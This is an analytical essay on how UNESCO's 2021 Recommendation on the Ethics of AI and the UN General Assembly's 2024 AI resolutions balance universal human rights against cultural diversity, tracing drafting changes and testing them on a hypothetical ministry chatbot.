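# UNESCO and United Nations standards for AI: universal human rights and cultural diversity

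## Human rights, cultural diversity and the force of UN texts

Between 2021 and 2024 the United Nations system produced three texts on the values that artificial intelligence (AI) should respect in every country. They raise the question of whether AI everywhere should follow one set of values and, if so, whose. A small number of companies in a few countries build most of the AI systems that the rest of the world uses, so their choices about privacy, religion or the position of women affect users elsewhere. All three texts take international human rights law as the common standard and also commit to respecting cultural diversity. People have argued about how to reconcile those two commitments since before the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

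The earliest of the texts is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) ("the Recommendation"), which sets out values, principles and policy advice. The member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolution 78/265, dates from 21 March 2024 and concerns AI for sustainable development. The United Nations' *Governing AI for humanity* (2024), published in September 2024, is the final report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI ("the Advisory Body"), a group of 39 experts. It proposes new international arrangements for governing AI.

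### What kind of texts these are

The Recommendation, the resolution and the Advisory Body's report do not legally bind states. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally consent to its terms. The Recommendation and the resolution are soft law, which means agreed international texts that guide states without legally binding them. The Advisory Body's report has even less standing because no state adopted it. Its members served in a personal capacity, so their proposals do not commit any government, including their own.

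Article IV of UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) distinguishes recommendations from treaties, which UNESCO calls conventions. The General Conference, the assembly of all members, can adopt a recommendation by a simple majority, but a convention needs two thirds. Under the rules in UNESCO's *Manual of the General Conference* (1996), the Conference uses a recommendation to set out principles and norms and invite states to apply them through legislation or other steps, while it submits a convention to states for ratification. If a draft convention falls short of two thirds, the same rules allow the Conference to turn it into a draft recommendation, which suggests that a recommendation carries less weight.

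A recommendation carries some duties. Each member state must submit it to the competent national authorities within a year and later report on what it has done. The Right to Education Initiative's *UNESCO instruments* page describes states as "politically and morally obliged" to carry out such texts. But members wrote into the AI Recommendation that states apply it "on a voluntary basis". The news agency IPS, in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), observed that some of the states that had just agreed AI should not be used for mass surveillance were known to use it for that purpose.

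General Assembly resolutions have a similar standing. Article 10 of the UN Charter empowers the Assembly to make recommendations. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations, explains that only Security Council resolutions can bind member states. According to the guide, the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus.

Resolution 78/265 passed without a vote. Under this procedure, the presiding officer announces that the body seems ready to adopt the text, and the text passes if no delegation objects or asks for a vote. A single state can force a vote. UNCITRAL (2007), the UN's trade law commission, collected the UN legal office's opinions on the practice. The office held that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, not unanimity, and that a state may let a text through while putting its reservations on record.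 It treated "without a vote" as the weakest form of consensus, since the phrase may imply that delegations "do not consider themselves too closely associated with the adopted text".

Adoption by 193 states without objection does not change a recommendation's legal status either. It does help politically, because a government that raised no objection will find it harder to dismiss the text later as somebody else's. But every delegation has to accept the wording, which tends to make it vague on a subject as sensitive as culture.

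### The dispute over universal rights

Universalism is the view that every person is owed the same basic rights, whatever their culture or state. Cultural relativism is the view that moral standards hold only within a culture, so none can be imposed on everyone. The UN encountered both views early in its history, in 1947, when a UN commission under Eleanor Roosevelt was preparing a declaration of rights and UNESCO was surveying opinion around the world. According to the American Anthropological Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the association's reply.

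That reply, the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), rests on three propositions. The first is that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. The second is that nobody has discovered a technique for ranking cultures by quality. The third is that standards are "relative to the culture from which they derive", so a declaration applies less to mankind as a whole to the extent that it is built on one culture's moral code. With colonial history in mind, the association's board argued that Western powers had treated their own values as absolutes and used them to justify ruling, exploiting and sometimes exterminating other peoples. It also pointed out that slave-owners had written the American Bill of Rights.

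The historical charge is serious, but the reasoning has a gap. Even if nobody can rank cultures, it does not follow that everybody must respect them, because a duty of respect is itself a standard for all peoples. The board did not oppose a declaration as such, and itself asked for "world-wide standards of freedom and justice" based on the principle that a man is free when he lives as his society defines freedom. Under that principle, a dissenter has only the rights that their society already recognises. The board saw that some governments oppress their own people, and answered that a people's "underlying cultural values" might act as a brake on them, which was optimistic two years after the fall of Nazi Germany. The American Anthropological Association later changed course. Its 1999 declaration starts from the "base line" of the Universal Declaration and accepts a duty to protest when any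 culture denies people the chance to realise their humanity.

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, including Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet Union. The drafters presented it as a common standard for all peoples and all nations. It includes a right to take part in cultural life (Article 27), but not the general right to live by one's own traditions that the anthropologists had asked for. The Declaration was a resolution too, so it was not binding in itself. States turned most of it into treaty law in 1966 with two covenants, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights.

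By 1993 governments had taken up the argument from culture. Asian ministers met in Bangkok that spring to prepare for a world conference on human rights, and the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993) has been cited ever since as the manifesto of "Asian values", though its wording is more careful than that reputation suggests. In paragraph 7 the ministers stressed the universality of human rights and added "that no violation of human rights can be justified". Much of the rest concerns who may enforce rights. The ministers insisted on non-interference, objected to tying development aid to human rights, and gave states the primary responsibility for protection. But two passages go further. The preamble warns against "the imposition of incompatible values", and paragraph 8 concedes that rights are universal but requires people to consider them with regard to "national and regional particularities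 and various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds". A government could read that requirement as allowing it to choose its own methods or to refuse a right.

Asian civil society groups also challenged their own governments over who speaks for a culture. In the *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998), they called theories of "Asian Values" a "thin disguise" for authoritarianism and reported a growing awareness of rights among ordinary people. The charter does not establish what most Asians thought, but it weakens any inference about a people's beliefs from their government's statements.

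The world conference met in Vienna in June 1993. A United Nations booklet for the conference's twentieth anniversary recalled disputes that had seemed "deep and potentially irreconcilable". The delegates got past them in paragraph 5 of the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993), which keeps the Bangkok phrase about particularities and backgrounds almost word for word but reverses the emphasis. The Bangkok text had made particularity the main point and universality the concession. Under paragraph 5, states must bear the particularities in mind, but their duty is to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems".

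Other paragraphs are stricter. A lack of development does not justify curtailing rights (paragraph 10), and gender-based violence that results from "cultural prejudice" is incompatible with human dignity (paragraph 18). Members of minorities have a right to enjoy their own culture and use their own language (paragraph 19). Paragraph 11 contains an early warning that advances in information technology may harm human rights. The delegates did not explain what a state may do when it bears a culture in mind.

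Article 4 of UNESCO's 2001 Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity bars anyone from invoking cultural diversity to infringe human rights guaranteed by international law or to limit their scope. The *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions*, a treaty that UNESCO's General Conference adopted on 20 October 2005, repeats this rule and also affirms states' sovereign right to pursue their own cultural policies. Article 2(1) of the Convention bases the rule on the premise that diversity survives only where people have freedom of expression and can choose their own cultural expressions. On this view, rights protect cultures from the state and from their own most powerful members.

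Article 4 of the 2001 declaration covers any appeal to cultural diversity, but it is soft law. Article 2(1) of the 2005 convention binds the parties, but it forbids only the use of the convention's own provisions against human rights, so a state that argues from culture on some other basis does not breach it. The preamble to UNESCO's Recommendation on AI names the convention but not the declaration.

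### Where human rights law itself bends

A universal right need not produce the same rule everywhere, because international law allows states to limit most rights. For example, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of expression but lets states restrict it only to protect the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The restriction must also be set out in a law clear enough for people to know what it forbids. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would do, and proportionate, meaning that the damage to the right is not out of scale with the benefit.

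A government might order social media platforms to run an AI filter against incitement to violence. A filter that catches explicit calls to kill, with human review and a way to appeal, could pass the test. One that deletes every post naming the president would fail the necessity requirement, even if the statute behind it were clear.

"Public morals" is the ground on which culture can most easily justify limits on rights. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, restricted its use in a 1993 comment on freedom of religion. It held that limits meant to protect morals must rest on principles that do not derive exclusively from a single tradition. Some rights allow no limits. No aim justifies torture or slavery, and the freedom to hold an opinion or belief is absolute, although the freedom to express or practise it can be limited.

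States also have different duties depending on which treaties they have ratified. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 5 October 1998, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*, but has not ratified it. *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, lists six UN rights treaties to which China was a party by mid-2014, including the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States ratified the civil and political covenant in 1992 but never ratified the economic and social one, which it signed in 1977. The two leading AI powers are therefore each outside a different one of the two core covenants. As a result, a Chinese user whose government censors a chatbot cannot rely on Article 19 of the civil and political covenant as a treaty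 obligation, and an American worker replaced by software cannot rely on the economic covenant's right to work.

Even a state that ratifies a treaty can enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state. States have entered many reservations on religious grounds to the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. Saudi Arabia ratified it in 2000 on the condition that it need not observe any term that contradicts Islamic law. Israel entered reservations about women serving as judges in religious courts and about the religious laws that govern marriage. The convention forbids reservations incompatible with its object and purpose. Several European states objected to the Saudi reservation on that ground but continued to treat Saudi Arabia as a party.

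The name a state gives its declaration also doesn't determine whether it is a reservation. When China attached a "statement" to the economic covenant's article on trade unions, the Netherlands replied in 2002 that a statement can be a reservation if it excludes or modifies the effect of a provision.

### Three claims made in the name of culture

People who say that AI should respect cultural differences can be asking for different things. Some make a claim for representation, asking that AI serve and reflect a people's language, knowledge and culture. For example, a community might ask for a medical chatbot that works in its own language and recognizes the local names for illnesses. Nothing in human rights law conflicts with such a claim, and the minority rights in the Vienna text support it.

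A claim for discretion is a demand that each state be free to choose how to implement a shared standard. For example, two countries may both accept that people need a remedy when an algorithm wrongly refuses them a loan, but one may set up an AI regulator while the other relies on its courts. Most of what the ministers asked for at Bangkok was discretion of this kind.

A claim for exemption demands that a culture's values override a human right where the two conflict. A government makes this claim if it uses facial recognition to find women who break a religious dress code and answers complaints about privacy and equality by saying that its tradition comes first. Article 4 of the 2001 declaration rules this out, yet states such as Saudi Arabia have made very similar claims in treaty reservations. Governments have reason to avoid stating the claim openly. The same government could describe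 the cameras as its national way of protecting public order, which sounds like discretion, or as a lawful limit in defence of morals. It would then have to show that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, and that those morals do not come from one tradition alone.

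## UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation at its 41st session, in Paris. The text has 141 numbered paragraphs. It first sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and life in peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles, such as proportionality, privacy and human oversight, express these values more concretely. The text then lists what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data, gender, culture and health.

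The Recommendation mainly addresses UNESCO's member states, which both regulate and use AI. It also offers ethical guidance to "AI actors", UNESCO's term for any person or body involved in at least one stage of an AI system's life, from research to disposal. The term covers programmers, ministries and people who use chatbots.

The Recommendation contains no procedure for training a model's values and no method for deciding how a chatbot should answer, for example, a question about divorce or blasphemy. Under paragraph 67, states should promote development teams and training datasets that reflect their populations, and under paragraph 71, they should keep checking the quality of training data.

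### How the text treats culture

The balance between culture and rights shifted during drafting. In spring 2020, an expert group set up by UNESCO's director-general wrote the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020). The group planned a public consultation for June and July, then revised the text as the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (the "revised draft"). Governments met in 2021, and the *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), dated 25 June, already has the final wording on customs and human rights.

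The change begins in the preamble, which went from treating diversity as an obstacle to treating it as something to protect. In the May 2020 version, the experts listed "the diversity of ethical orientations and cultures" among the barriers to understanding and implementing AI. In the final text, the members express concern that AI may "disrupt local and regional ethical standards and values". But the preamble gives no criteria for deciding which local standards deserve protection, and these standards can include both a norm of caring for elderly parents at home and a norm that daughters do not inherit.

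Paragraph 8 sets the objectives. Under 8(a) the members want "a universal framework of values, principles and actions", consistent with international law. Under 8(c) they undertake to protect, promote and respect human rights, but only to respect cultural diversity. The revised draft of this paragraph did not mention cultural diversity.

Paragraph 11 deals with conflicts between values. The experts had written of "inevitable trade-offs" and of choosing which value to prioritize in a given context. The final text refers more cautiously to possible tensions, and requires any limit on a human right to have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Human rights law already applies a similar test, so a government gains no extra power to restrict a right by describing a conflict as one between ethical values.

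Paragraph 14 leaves the most room for different ways of life. It says AI should improve people's quality of life, but lets individuals or groups define "quality of life" for themselves as long as their definition does not violate human rights or dignity. One community might want AI to save it time, while another might want to keep slow, face-to-face dealings with officials. The May 2020 version ruled out definitions that involved physical or mental harm or diminished dignity. The experts then replaced harm with human rights, which is a wider limit because a person can lose a right without suffering physical or mental harm. By June 2021 the paragraph also protected a "human community" from harm, including cultural harm. This helps a minority whose language is dying out, but a government could also cite it against members of the community who want to change its customs.

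Several paragraphs of the Recommendation address what is in effect a claim for representation. States should promote access to AI with locally relevant content and respect for multilingualism (paragraph 28). They should also require AI actors to disclose and combat stereotyping, with particular attention to regions where data are scarce (paragraph 66).

Paragraphs 94 to 98 are more specific, encouraging states to use AI to preserve heritage, including endangered and indigenous languages, and to examine how translation software and voice assistants affect the way people speak. If an assistant works only in a national language, dialect speakers may gradually stop using their dialect. States should also train artists to judge AI tools, guard against concentration in the cultural market, and work with technology companies so that recommendation algorithms make local content easier to find. None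 of these measures conflicts with anyone's rights, and the practical obstacle is money. The language provisions also have the weakest wording, since states "are encouraged to" act on them.

Paragraph 82 promotes research into how specific ethical frameworks apply in specific cultures. The May 2020 version went further and proposed investigating "what sorts of equality and fairness are appropriate in different cultures". That wording comes close to cultural relativism, because if the kind of equality a person is owed depends on their culture, a government can present unequal treatment as the kind of equality appropriate to its culture. The final wording permits the study of, for example, Buddhist or Islamic approaches to AI without suggesting that equality varies between cultures.

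Paragraph 120 concerns exports and appears in neither 2020 draft. Under it, developers from countries with ethical standards on AI should follow those standards when they export to countries where such standards "may not exist", while respecting international law and the importing country's laws, standards and practices. The members did not explain what a company should do if its home standards forbid something the customer's laws require.

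### Paragraph 65: customs and the precedence of human rights

Only paragraph 65 names local customs and religious traditions. It says states should adopt policies to ensure that AI actors' actions are consistent with "international human rights law, standards and principles". In doing so, states should take cultural and social diversity, including these customs and traditions, "into full consideration", "with due regard to the precedence and universality of human rights".

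Each new draft gave human rights more weight. The May 2020 version mainly required ensuring that AI actors showed "awareness and respect" for customs and traditions, with consistency with human rights added at the end as a condition. The revised draft put human rights first but kept "awareness and respect". By June 2021, the text had replaced that phrase with "full consideration" and added the clause on precedence. This is a weaker duty towards customs, since someone can fully consider a custom and still reject it. The drafts don't show which governments wanted the change.

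"Precedence" is a strong word because it ranks human rights above cultural practices. The Vienna Declaration of 1993 requires states to bear cultural backgrounds in mind while protecting all rights, but that passage does not rank the two. The phrase "due regard" weakens the Recommendation's wording, because in ordinary legal usage it obliges a decision-maker to take something properly into account, but not necessarily to follow it. A government could argue that it had weighed the precedence of human rights and found that a custom mattered more in a particular case.

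That reading is hard to sustain, because a government that puts a custom first has not had due regard to the *precedence* of rights. The opening clause also requires consistency with human rights law and makes no exception for custom. Paragraph 65 therefore allows no exemption from human rights on cultural grounds.

A government that wants to resist has better arguments elsewhere in the text. The revised draft required new national laws on AI to comply with international human rights law. From June 2021, the text instead required them to comply with "Member States' human rights law obligations", which is a narrower standard for a state that has stayed out of a treaty or entered a reservation to it. The same phrase appears in paragraph 57, which says public authorities should prohibit a use of AI that would violate those obligations. Paragraph 65 kept the broader wording, which refers to "standards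 and principles" and so covers more than the treaties a state has accepted, but it contains no prohibition.

Paragraph 141 has a similar limit. It bars anyone from reading the Recommendation as approval for acts contrary to human rights, but like the comparable clause in UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural expressions, it applies only when someone cites the text itself to justify such acts. By June 2021 the paragraph also preserved states' "obligations or rights under international law", and a state could count its treaty reservations among those rights.

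Other changes between the drafts point in different directions:

| Subject | May 2020 version | Revised draft | June 2021 and final texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds that make no difference to human dignity | Include sexual orientation | Include sexual orientation and gender identity | Include neither, but end with "any other grounds" |
| National rules | Countries may develop rules "appropriate to their cultures" | No such clause | No such clause |
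| AI that makes cultures more alike | No clause | States and others should monitor and address "any homogenizing tendency" | No clause |
| Local access | No matching clause | AI in the languages of communities' choice | Locally relevant content, with respect for multilingualism |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No clause | No clause | AI should not serve these purposes |
| International legal framework for cooperation | States should consider one | States should develop one | No clause |
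| "On a voluntary basis" | Absent | Absent | Present |

The general statement about human rights became stronger, but some specific protections disappeared. A gay man refused a service by an automated system can still rely on "any other grounds", but a government that denies his claim can point out that the list does not include sexual orientation. The most likely explanation is that governments found it easier to agree that rights take precedence than to agree on a full list of the people who most need them. Cultural protections also became weaker, because the text no longer includes a choice of language for communities or the warning about homogenization.

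### An example: the ministry's chatbot

Suppose a ministry commissions a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about public services. It wants the chatbot to speak the local language and use local forms of address. It also wants the chatbot to withhold information about women's equal inheritance, because custom forbids such inheritance.

Paragraph 28 directly supports the language request, and under paragraph 14 people may decide for themselves that courteous, familiar speech is part of a good life. Under paragraph 65, the developer should fully consider the custom. The request creates no tension for paragraph 11 to resolve, and paragraph 141 is relevant only if a right is at stake. The forms of address need some care, though. The chatbot could use an honorific for elders without harming anyone, but if it addressed married women only through their husbands, or used an inferior form for people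 of a low caste, it would subordinate them, which paragraph 14 rules out.

The inheritance request fails under the same paragraphs. In the first case, national law gives daughters equal shares and only custom opposes this. Paragraph 11 requires a lawful basis for any limit on women's access to information, and a custom that contradicts the law does not supply one. Even if the government passed a statute to withhold the information, it would have to show that keeping women ignorant of their rights was necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The ministry might argue under paragraph 14 that discussing equal shares harms the community's culture, but the community includes women, and a group's idea of a good life counts only if it violates nobody's rights.

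Paragraph 28 does not help the ministry either. It mentions the needs of different "cultural systems", but it also lists girls and women among those whose needs count and calls for no discrimination of any kind. Under paragraph 65, officials should consider the custom and then put the women's rights first. Under paragraph 141, the ministry cannot present the Recommendation's respect for diversity as permission to override those rights.

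The case is harder if the statute itself gives daughters smaller shares and the state has entered a reservation to the convention on discrimination against women. The ministry could then say that it meets the standard in paragraph 57 because it is violating none of its own obligations. Paragraph 65 still counts against the ministry, because international standards on equality do not depend on one state's reservation. The Recommendation cannot change the inheritance law, but it most clearly supports giving accurate information, so the chatbot should tell a woman what the law gives her and how she can challenge it.

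The ministry also has a lawful alternative that falls under the claim for discretion. The chatbot could give the full legal position, explain that local custom differs, and tell users where to find a religious or community adviser. The claim would no longer cover this if the chatbot sent only women to the adviser, or sent them before telling them their rights.

### Assessment tools and the problem of enforcement

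In the example, the government that should apply paragraph 65 is also the customer that wants to break it. The members provided for two tools that might expose such a conflict. One is a readiness assessment, which helps a state judge its legal, economic, technological, societal, cultural and other preparedness to carry out the Recommendation. The text does not define cultural readiness. It could mean that enough material exists to train a model in the local language, that people know enough about AI to question it, or that local customs present no obstacle to AI. The last reading would repeat the mistake the members removed from the preamble.

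In an Ethical Impact Assessment, assessors should identify a particular AI system's effects on human rights, especially the rights of marginalized people, and help citizens take part. The process should be multicultural and include a gender perspective. Under paragraph 131, UNESCO's method is based on international human rights law. If AI actors identify a system as a potential risk to human rights, they should test it broadly before releasing it. An honest assessment of the ministry's chatbot would therefore find the problem with inheritance before any woman used the chatbot.

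However, the public might not hear of it. The revised draft called for public authorities' assessments to be open to the public, but the final text adds "where appropriate". The readiness assessment became a service for "interested" states. The experts had also proposed including a comparative index in UNESCO's reporting on national policies, so that citizens could compare their government with others. The index had been dropped by June 2021.

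These changes support the criticism that the Recommendation is too vague and has no means of enforcement. It creates no body that could hear a complaint from the woman in the example. Audrey Azoulay, then head of UNESCO, described the text as "giving States the responsibility to apply it at their level" and said that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly, according to Trends MENA. Paragraph 55 also encourages states to set up strong enforcement and remedies. A country with independent courts could use the Recommendation as a model for binding law, but in a country without them, the government's reports on itself will not help the woman much.

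UNESCO has also sought commitments from companies. *8 global tech firms commit to ethical AI in collaboration with UNESCO* (Arab News, 2024) reports that Microsoft, Lenovo, Mastercard and five other organizations pledged in February 2024 to guarantee human rights when they design, buy, sell and use AI. The eight did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which build the strongest public models.

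### The Riyadh forum and the United States

UNESCO runs a Global Forum on the Ethics of AI to advance the Recommendation. Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth forum in Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists safeguarding human rights among the forum's purposes.

Ministers adopted a joint declaration there behind closed doors. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), participants stressed the importance of continuing to rely on the Recommendation. They also called on UNESCO to give more help with national strategies that take account of different national contexts and cultural and linguistic diversity. In Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, president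 of the Saudi Data and AI Authority, advised countries to start from common principles and tailor their policies to "national priorities and cultural contexts".

As stated, that is a claim for discretion, which the Recommendation allows. But given Saudi Arabia's reservation to the convention on discrimination against women, "cultural contexts" could cover much more than the choice of a regulator. Five years after the Recommendation's adoption, governments still support it, but it is less clear that they all interpret it the same way.

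The United States was not a member of UNESCO when the General Conference adopted the Recommendation. It had left at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until July 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again at the end of December 2026. The Recommendation's guidance extends to American companies as AI actors, but it relies mainly on governments to get companies to follow it, and the US government, which is best placed to influence those companies, took no part in adopting it.

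### Is the Recommendation Western?

Critics often argue that AI ethics texts present Western ideas, above all the priority of the individual, as universal. The drafting history partly supports this. In the preamble, the members acknowledge that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". In the 2020 drafts, the experts listed frameworks that came largely from bodies such as the European Union, the Council of Europe, the OECD and the G7, although the list also included working groups of the African Union and the Arab League. Governments had removed the list by June 2021, but this did not by itself change the ideas the experts had taken from it. Paragraph 120 is open to the same criticism, because a country may have a well-developed ethical tradition without having written any standards for AI.

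People are entitled to claim ideas that originated elsewhere. The Asian groups behind the *Asian Human Rights Charter* relied on universal rights against their own governments. The Recommendation also contains an idea that probably came from elsewhere. In the May 2020 version, under the heading "Living in harmony", the experts described each person as part of a larger whole that is "diminished when others are diminished in any way". The South African archbishop Desmond Tutu had used almost the same words to describe ubuntu, a southern African ethic in which people are understood through their relationships with others. The resemblance suggests influence but does not prove it, because the experts did not name ubuntu or Tutu.

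Governments kept the idea but changed its wording. In the revised draft, living in harmony meant a permanent search for "non-conflictual" relations, "tending towards consensus with others". By June 2021 the passage no longer mentioned harmony or consensus. It said instead that the greater whole "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive", and the members had added freedom and autonomous decision-making to the things that AI should not undermine. A duty to seek consensus weighs most heavily on the person who disagrees, such as a daughter who claims her share of the inheritance against her family's wishes. The final wording leaves her free to object while still treating her as part of a larger whole, though a critic could see the change as a return to Western individualism.

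## The General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the General Assembly took up AI, many governments were writing rules for it, and the United States wanted to lead. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the US government to work towards an international framework. Resolution 78/265 follows that instruction and borrows the order's phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note from the American Society of International Law.

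The negotiations took three months. US officials admitted to "lots of heated conversations" and named China, Russia and Cuba among the countries they had engaged, the Khaleej Times reported. The draft that first reached the UN General Assembly had 55 sponsors, not including China. The UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024) lists 123 sponsors for the final text. China and Saudi Arabia had joined, but Russia, Cuba and Iran had not. The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March 2024.

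Most of the resolution concerns economic development. The Assembly resolves to close the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, asks states to help with funding, training and technology, and presents AI as a way to reach the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. The preamble limits "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems to "the non-military domain", which leaves out autonomous weapons. It does not explain where that domain ends, although soldiers and police may use the same face recognition software. Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* reports that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, hoped the talks would be a model for later discussions of military AI.

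### Rights, national priorities and languages

Paragraph 5 has the strongest wording. The Assembly emphasizes there that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout an AI system's life. It then calls on states and, "where applicable", other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, or whose use creates "undue risks" for people's enjoyment of their rights.

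Few systems would meet the first description. Police can use face recognition to find a missing child or to identify everyone at a protest, so a government could argue that the system can be used lawfully. Software built to pick out members of one ethnic group for detention would be a clearer case. "Undue risks" covers more systems, but the Assembly did not explain how much risk is undue or who decides.

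Paragraph 5 of the resolution is stricter than UNESCO's Recommendation in one respect. It refers to international human rights law in general, whereas paragraph 57 of the Recommendation concerns uses of AI that violate a state's own obligations. A state that has not joined a treaty can therefore rely less on the wording of paragraph 5, though it can still argue that the treaty does not bind it. Paragraph 5 makes no exception for culture, so it does not support a claim to exemption on cultural grounds.

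Paragraph 6 leaves states discretion over how they regulate AI. It encourages them to promote trustworthy AI in ways that suit their "national priorities and circumstances", so one country could pass a single AI law while another relied on existing regulators. This discretion does not extend to paragraph 5, so a government cannot use it to avoid the duty to respect rights.

But they do apply to the practical measures, because those are in the sub-paragraphs of paragraph 6. These measures include work against discriminatory datasets (6(h)), protection of personal data (6(j)), human review of automated decisions (6(k)) and assessments of a system's effect on human rights (6(l)). A government can therefore accept paragraph 5 in full but decide that impact assessments are not a national priority, which would make it less likely to discover that it was breaking paragraph 5.

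Paragraph 6(m) addresses the claim for representation. It says states should promote AI systems that "advance, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity", taking multilingualism into account in training data, "particularly for the large language models". Large language models, which UNESCO's Recommendation does not name, power chatbots and learn to produce text from very large collections of writing.

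The resolution's reference to training data covers only languages. A developer could meet it by training a model on machine-translated American websites, and get fluent Swahili with American assumptions about family, law and food. Paragraph 6(m) sets cultural diversity as an aim but gives no advice on how to achieve it.

The resolution mentions neither customs nor religion, and it has no counterpart to paragraph 65 of UNESCO's Recommendation, under which states are to consider customs and religious traditions while giving precedence to human rights. In the preamble the Assembly takes note of the Recommendation, but under its own drafting conventions "taking note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so the reference does not bring paragraph 65 into the resolution.

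Paragraph 6(m) would support offering the inheritance chatbot in the local language, but withholding information about women's equal shares would conflict with paragraph 5. The ministry could run the same chatbot with that information restored, so the call to stop using it would apply only if the omission counted as an undue risk.

### China's resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, again without a vote. China led the resolution, which concerns helping developing countries acquire the infrastructure, skills and money they need for AI. The draft initially had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran and Syria but no Western country. Of these, only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia had also been among the first sponsors of the American draft.

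More than 140 states, including the United States and Russia, had sponsored China's July resolution by the time it was adopted. India had sponsored the American resolution in March but did not sponsor the Chinese one. The July resolution reaffirms the March resolution, which Russia, Cuba and Iran had not sponsored, yet all three sponsored the July text. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary in ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

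The July resolution's principles on human rights are similar to those of the March resolution, but it gives less detail. Paragraph 3 emphasizes that human rights and fundamental freedoms "must be respected", and paragraph 2 asks for full respect for them in national AI plans. China's representative also told the Assembly that AI systems should help promote and protect human rights, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. But the resolution does not call for an end to the use of systems that cannot comply with human rights. It repeats much of the March definition of trustworthy AI but omits "privacy preserving", and it does not mention privacy anywhere else.

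Neither resolution uses the word "sovereignty". The July text comes closer to the idea by referring repeatedly to developing countries' "needs, policies and priorities" and stating that member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in AI. Equality between states does not guarantee the equality of persons that universalism requires, since a government with an equal share of AI can use it against some of its citizens. Fu also used the July resolution in a trade dispute, arguing that a proposed US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI did not fit the resolution's call for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that also appears in the American text.

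Paragraph 7 of the Chinese-led July resolution repeats the March wording on linguistic and cultural diversity almost unchanged. Paragraph 8 goes slightly further on representation by adding Indigenous Peoples and local communities, which the March resolution does not mention, to the groups that face barriers to AI. Neither resolution includes guidance on what to do when a custom conflicts with a right.

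### The price of consensus

Nine civil society organizations responded to the March resolution in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. They praised paragraph 5, saying it had been "an uphill battle" to get such language accepted, and urged states to go further by banning emotion recognition and gender detection. They objected to the exclusion of military AI, arguing that blanket exemptions are inconsistent with international law and that nobody has defined the boundary for systems with both military and civilian uses. They also complained that paragraph 6 hedged the call for "inclusive and equitable" participation, and that the Assembly had negotiated the text in plenary instead of through its usual committees. They acknowledged that the resolution has no enforcement mechanism.

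The American account was more triumphant. Thomas-Greenfield declared that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", though adoption without a vote does not establish that they all agreed. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, a press account of the meeting, includes no other delegation's statement on the text. According to the Associated Press, the ambassadors of the Bahamas, Japan, Morocco, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom praised the resolution at a news conference afterwards. All six countries were sponsors, so their praise does not show what Russia or Iran thought.

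Still, the absence of a vote is meaningful, because governments that disliked the AI text could have asked for one. Six days earlier, the Assembly had voted on a resolution on Islamophobia, which passed by 115 votes to none with 44 abstentions.

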